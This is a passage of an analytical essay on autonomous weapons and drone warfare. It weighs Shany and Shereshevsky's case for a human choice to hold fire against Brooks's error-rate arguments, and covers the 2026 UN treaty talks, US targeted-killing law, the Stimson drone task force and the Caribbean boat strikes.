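They answer that a soldier can decline to kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed enemy run along the top of a trench. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. The philosopher Michael Walzer later collected this and similar stories. For Shany and Shereshevsky, it hardly matters whether the soldier acts from pity, principle or whim, so they avoid the reply that soldiers also feel rage. They care that the outcome was open until the last moment. The soldier keeps some agency apart from his role in the war, and his enemy can hope to be spared.

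This is why campaigners stress that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. How many people die in a war depends partly on how often armies hold back from attacks they could lawfully make. Autonomous weapons could use all the force the law allows against every legitimate target, all the time.

So a machine with a better legal record could still kill more people. In the invented army, the machine makes 4 fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers in 100 encounters. Suppose that each wrongful attack kills one person, and that each of the 90 clear targets is a single enemy fighter whom the machine would kill. If soldiers deliberately spare one in 15 of those fighters, they save 6 lives, more than the 4 the machine saves. If they spare one in 45, they save only 2, and the machine kills fewer people overall. Judging which army is more humane therefore requires some idea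 of how often soldiers hold their fire, as well as the error rates.

Heller, writing two years before this article, gives reasons to expect a low figure. Soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and have little time to think about the life they are taking. Distance does not reliably make people more reflective either, and he quotes one drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant. Mercy can also endanger others. Orwell presumed that the man with the trousers was carrying a message to an officer, and if he was, sparing him may have put Orwell's own side in danger.

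These points don't refute the claim that choice has value in itself, since a freedom can be worth having even if it is rare and badly used. But last-moment mercy of Orwell's kind mainly benefits enemy combatants, whom the law allows soldiers to kill, while fewer errors would mainly benefit people whom the law forbids them to kill. A mother living beside the mortar could fairly ask why her children should face a higher risk to preserve a gunner's freedom to choose.

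Which weapons the argument covers is also unclear. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so shells seem to fail this test. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that the gunner chose a particular place a minute earlier, but then a shell differs from a loitering drone partly in how long before the strike a human made that choice. Heller would replace the standard with "meaningful human certification", which moves the human judgment from the individual attack to the approval of the weapon.

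Shany and Shereshevsky make two concessions that bring them closer to Brooks than their conclusion suggests. They accept that their objection could be overridden if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They also accept that it would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held fire when the law allowed them to shoot, though they see few signs that governments plan to do this. They give no figure for "dramatically", but a fall from 10 wrongful attacks to 6 probably would not qualify, while a fall to 1 might. Brooks's moral premise is that one ought to choose the way of fighting that leads to fewer unlawful deaths. The concessions support a weaker version, in which the improvement must be large enough to justify giving up the human choice to hold fire.

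They do not think existing law clearly prohibits the weapons. They look for support in human rights law and in the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch also relies on the clause. But Shany and Shereshevsky warn that governments may ignore duties that lawyers derive from general principles. In 2009 the ICRC derived such a duty, to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and key states rejected it.

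### The treaty talks

A treaty would avoid that problem. Governments set up a formal group of experts under the UN conventional weapons convention in 2016, as Human Rights Watch had urged. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks support for the draft, which the Netherlands, as chair, has revised since 2024. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

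The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Four days earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. A rule that only limited such killing might still allow Wittes's submarine hunter. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

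When the talks ended on 21 November, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but again left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal this year. The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". The convention works by consensus, so any government that resisted binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

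## Drones, targeted killing and the blurred line between war and peace

Throughout 2013 and 2014, Brooks wrote and testified about strikes by remotely piloted drones, which the proposed ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. Humans made the decision to fire in these strikes, but Brooks still objected that hardly anyone outside the US government could tell whether those people had any right to kill.

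### Precise, cheap and tempting

Brooks wrote in *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance* (2013), a draft book chapter, that "there's something about drones that makes sane people crazy". She thought critics blamed the aircraft for things that are equally true of other weapons. In *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing*, her April 2013 Senate testimony, she said that drones "as such" raise few new issues, because people have killed from a distance since the invention of the bow and arrow. She also doubted that drone pilots treat killing as a video game, since they watch their victims more closely than bomber crews do. An Air Force study had found 17 percent of drone pilots "clinically distressed".

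Brooks compared civilian deaths from drones with those from alternative weapons, much as she later would with robots. She cited the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group, which estimated that 344 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2012 killed 2,562 to 3,325 people, including 474 to 881 likely civilians. Civilians were perhaps a quarter of the dead. One estimate for air attacks in Afghanistan in 2007 was as high as 15 civilians killed for every combatant.

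Drones compare less well when deaths are counted per strike. The Bureau's figures work out to 1.4 to 2.6 civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan, while the more recent UN figures that Brooks cited for Afghanistan were as low as one civilian death for every ten airstrikes. Drones came close to that rate only later. The New America Foundation, where she was a fellow, counted three to nine civilian deaths in 72 strikes in Pakistan in 2011. Her claim that drones "almost certainly" kill civilians at a lower rate than most other means of warfare may be right, but it depends on the year, the measure and who counts as a civilian, which was in dispute.

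Brooks worried more about how drones affect the decision to use force. They make force seem cheaper, since a Predator cost about $5 million and an F-22 fighter about $150 million. They also make it less risky politically, because no American pilot can die, and less damaging morally and to the country's reputation, because they kill fewer bystanders. Officials are then tempted to use force more often and with "less wisdom." She pointed out that strikes had spread from Pakistan to Yemen and Somalia, and from senior al-Qaeda figures to minor militants, some of whom the United States identified only by their behavior. Heller finds the same objection the most persuasive one against autonomous weapons.

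Secrecy made all this harder to check. After the hearing, Brooks told PBS NewsHour, in *Congress Begins to Weigh In On Drone Strikes Policy* (2013), that the officials involved were serious people who cared about the law, but that it was not good enough for them to say "Just trust us on this".

### One strike under two bodies of law

Suppose a drone crew is watching a man drive alone on an empty road in Yemen. American intelligence officers believe, correctly, that he leads gunmen for a group allied with al-Qaeda. He is unarmed and on his way to visit his brother. Yemen's government has consented to a strike, and a missile kills him and hurts no one else.

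| | If the United States is at war with the group | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| What makes him a target | His place in the enemy's fighting force | Only an imminent threat to life |
| When the crew may fire | At any time, even while he sleeps | Only when nothing less would stop the threat |
| Arrest and trial | No duty to attempt either | A duty to arrest him if possible |
| This strike | Lawful | Murder |

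In a war, the crew would still have to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This strike would easily satisfy them, because the man is a fighter and no civilians are nearby. In a 2016 talk hosted by the Open Society Foundations, Brooks said that a drone strike in a war is no different, morally or legally, from an American soldier on D-Day shooting a German machine gunner.

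Without a war, Yemen's consent only allows American aircraft to operate there, and does not entitle either government to kill a man without trial when he is threatening nobody at that moment. In her testimony, Brooks compared such strikes to the 1976 killing of Orlando Letelier, a Chilean dissident, by Chilean agents who planted a car bomb in Washington. The US government called it murder. She thought Chile would today call it a targeted killing and borrow the American legal arguments.

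The same missile strike on a man on an empty road can be a lawful act in war and a murder outside it. "If it's not a war, they're just murders", Brooks said in the talk. "We don't know" whether drone strikes "are lawful wartime acts, or murders", she wrote in her book, in a passage quoted in New America's *The Fog of Forever War* (2016).

A man's status is often harder to settle than in this example. If he only raised money for the group, he might well be a civilian even in a war. Brooks compared the dispute to a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Human rights lawyers sincerely see a man in Yemen as a civilian, while government lawyers just as sincerely see him as a combatant.

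### When every threat is imminent

The Obama administration's second argument for targeted killing did not depend on being at war. A state may use force in self-defence against an imminent attack, and lawyers have traditionally taken "imminent" to mean concrete and immediate. On that reading, a state may not kill someone in self-defence until he is about to attack.

A leaked 2011 Justice Department white paper on the killing of US citizens abroad stretched the meaning of "imminent" a long way. *Drones and the International Rule of Law* (Brooks, 2013) summarizes its reasoning roughly as follows. Some al-Qaeda leaders are always plotting, and the government may not know about every plot, so it can never be confident that no attack is about to happen. An operational leader is therefore an imminent threat at all times, even without evidence of a specific plan. If officials classify the man on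 the road as an operational leader, this reasoning allows them to kill him even while he is on the way to his brother's house.

This reasoning also undermines the other limits on self-defence. Force has to be necessary and in proportion to the threat, but nobody can judge either if they know nothing about the threatened attack. American officials say a government may also act in another country without its consent if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Brooks calls this circular. If Pakistan refuses a strike because it thinks the target is harmless, the refusal counts as proof that Pakistan is unwilling.

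Even so, Brooks does not call the strikes illegal. She sees "not an issue of law-breaking, but of law's brokenness". An ordinary murder does little damage to the law against murder, because people can recognise it and punish the killer. Courts do more damage when they stretch self-defence until nobody knows which killings are murders. Countries also have no world court that can quickly settle what legal terms mean, so much depends on how other governments react. Few had either openly endorsed the American position or called the strikes unlawful.

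Brooks probably concedes too much here. She reports in her own article that most European scholars and courts reject the idea of a worldwide war with al-Qaeda. They look for an organised armed group, intense fighting and a specific zone where it takes place. Those tests are unclear in borderline cases, but they would rule out many strikes far from any battlefield. A rule is hard to enforce when a powerful government refuses to accept it, but that does not mean the rule has no content. Brooks would reply that if the strongest country can redefine a rule for itself, nobody can use the rule to predict what that country will do.

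### The drone task force

Brooks took these concerns into a ten-member task force that she chaired with John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US forces in the Middle East. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, published the task force's conclusions in *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014). The members had all worked in the executive branch and believed that officials chose targets in good faith. They accepted the government's legal arguments as plausible, but thought it "difficult to conclude" that the strikes were consistent with the rule of law.

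They explained why from the point of view of a villager in Yemen or Pakistan. He has no way to find out whether renting a building to a member of an allied group, or giving a meal to a relative who belongs to one, could make him a target. He also has no court in which to argue that the Americans have the wrong man.

The task force also doubted that the strikes were working. Extremist groups had spread from the Afghan-Pakistani border to countries as far apart as Nigeria and Syria, and the members knew of no serious government study of the benefits and drawbacks of routine strikes. Brooks told NPR that a series of tactical successes could leave "a lot of dead bad guys" while the problem spread elsewhere, because its causes were political. The spread of these groups makes the lack of a study hard to excuse, although it does not show that the strikes were the cause.

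Of the eight recommendations, five dealt with the use of lethal force. The task force wanted the government to:

- review the strategy behind the strikes, including their effect on local people and on recruitment by terrorist groups;
- acknowledge strikes after the event, publish the number of dead and explain the legal basis in detail;
- move responsibility for most strikes from the CIA to the military;
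- set up an independent commission to examine the policy and selected past strikes;
- work with other countries on rules for using force outside recognised battlefields.

Two of the others concerned export controls and civilian airspace. The last was a call for a government strategy on drone research that would cover the legal and ethical implications of autonomous weapons.

Publishing the facts of a strike would let outsiders judge whether the dead man was a fighter. It would not settle whether there was a war, and the commission would have no power to do so. In her testimony, Brooks had gone further, suggesting that Congress consider repealing the 2001 law that authorised force after the September 11 attacks. She also proposed a court to hear claims for damages after a strike, which might have to rule on whether the law of war applied at all. Judges could not review shots in a firefight,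 she said, but officials usually decide whether a suspect is a lawful target long before the strike. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 2006 that judges could examine such killings.

The Stimson Center task force mostly left autonomous weapons for a later study, but it warned that greater autonomy could speed up a conflict and lead to more human error by leaving people less time to decide. Eleven months later, Brooks presented human error as a reason to welcome autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if the weapons replace the people who make the errors. But commanders and political leaders would still have to make decisions, and they would have less time to think if the weapons acted faster.

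### The 2016 book and its remedies

*How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything* extends the problem from drone strikes to American government as a whole. *Publishers Weekly* called it "personal, if haphazard", but its main argument, as Brooks presented it in her talk, describes a simple cycle. After September 2001, officials began to treat terrorism, computer attacks and even poverty as matters of war. They gave the resulting work to the military and paid for it partly at the expense of civilian agencies such as the State Department. Those agencies became less capable, so officials gave the military still more to do, and soldiers now vaccinate cows and train parliamentarians.

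As war expands, wartime rules apply more widely, and they allow more killing, detention and secrecy than peacetime law. Brooks thinks societies have always needed a clear boundary between war and peace. Navajo raiders used a special vocabulary on the way to a fight, and on their return they drew a line in the sand and stepped over it before speaking normally again. A conflict with a scattered network of terrorists has no clear boundary between war and peace.

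Brooks argues that new technology matters mainly because it makes the boundary between war and peace harder to find. A weapon can be a hijacked airliner or a line of computer code, and it is unclear whether a hacker is a combatant. She called drones themselves "irrelevant", since a government could as easily murder a dissident with a poisoned umbrella. The talk does not repeat her case for autonomous weapons, and a more accurate weapon would do nothing to fix the problem the talk describes.

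Brooks thinks the old boundary between war and peace is gone, and she does not want to restore it. She said that calling something a war is "a political choice" and that people who invented two categories can invent a third. Her article mentions one proposal, a separate set of rules for small, repeated uses of force that fall between war and peace. In the talk, she asked for limits on targeted killings, more openness and independent checks, whatever the killings are called. She saw no chance that Congress would hand the military's new jobs back to civilians, so she wanted soldiers to do them better and more accountably.

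Aryeh Neier, the former president of the Open Society Foundations, who hosted the talk, feared that if governments rewrote the law of war in the climate since 2001, the new law would protect people less. He had found the existing law useful during El Salvador's civil war, when the air force attacked peasants who grew food for the guerrillas and claimed they were legitimate targets. Human rights groups used the law of war to argue that the peasants were civilians, and eventually prevailed. Neier also thought criticism had led American drone operators to stop hitting suspects at home with their families and wait until the suspects got into a vehicle.

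Brooks replied that these were small gains within a system that had let the government kill thousands of people in secret. She said that once human rights lawyers accept that the law of war applies, they have lost most of the argument. She added that the law of war might not need rewriting if governments created other rules alongside it.

Neier's worry also applies to those new rules. They could save lives if they replaced the law of war for strikes like the one in Yemen. But if most of those strikes are already illegal under peacetime law, a third category could legalise some of them. Governments that want to carry out strikes would help write the rules, so the rules seem at least as likely to legalise such strikes as to save lives.

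An aid worker in the audience was concerned about the practical effect on medical teams at the front, who rely on the distinction between civilians and combatants to explain why they are there and to negotiate access. Brooks shared the concern but said she had no answer.

### A perfect machine in a doubtful war

Truthdig's *How Everything Became War*, a review of Brooks's book, opens with the accuracy of the Hellfire missile, which rarely misses when a Predator drone fires it. But accuracy does not determine whether a man on a road in Yemen is a lawful target. Replacing the drone crew with an autonomous weapon that applies the law of war perfectly would not settle that question either. The weapon would identify him, check for bystanders and fire, but it would rely on someone else's decision that a war existed and that his group was the enemy.

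Brooks did not apply this point to autonomous weapons in her testimony or her talk, but it follows from what she said in both. It weakens her 2015 inference that fewer errors in each attack would mean fewer unlawful deaths overall. Suppose a government sends an autonomous weapon to kill a hundred members of a group with which it is not at war, and the weapon identifies all of them correctly. The weapon has made no errors by the standards of the law of war, but if none of the hundred posed an imminent threat, the killings were murders.

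Programmers could not easily solve this by having the machine determine whether there is a war. Software might estimate how intense the fighting is and how well organised the group is, but governments disagree about which tests to apply, and the government that owns the machine would choose them. Human drone crews are not preferable in general, because they depend on their superiors for the same decision. The problem also does not affect every war. Russia and Ukraine are clearly at war, and a machine that followed the rules there more faithfully than soldiers do would have most of the value Brooks claimed for it.

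American strikes on boats in the Caribbean are a harder case. On 2 September 2025, US forces hit a boat suspected of carrying drugs. *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*, a Just Security backgrounder, reports that they fired again 41 minutes later at two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with "narco-terrorists". The backgrounder rejects that claim. Sarah Harrison (2026) also rejects it in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder*, and thinks Congress is missing the point by debating war crimes.

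The second strike was almost certainly unlawful. Another analysis in Just Security concludes that killing the two survivors violated human rights law if there was no armed conflict, and was almost certainly a war crime if there was. A machine that followed the law of war perfectly would not have killed them. But if its operators had told it that there was a war and that the crew were enemy fighters, it would still have carried out the first strike.
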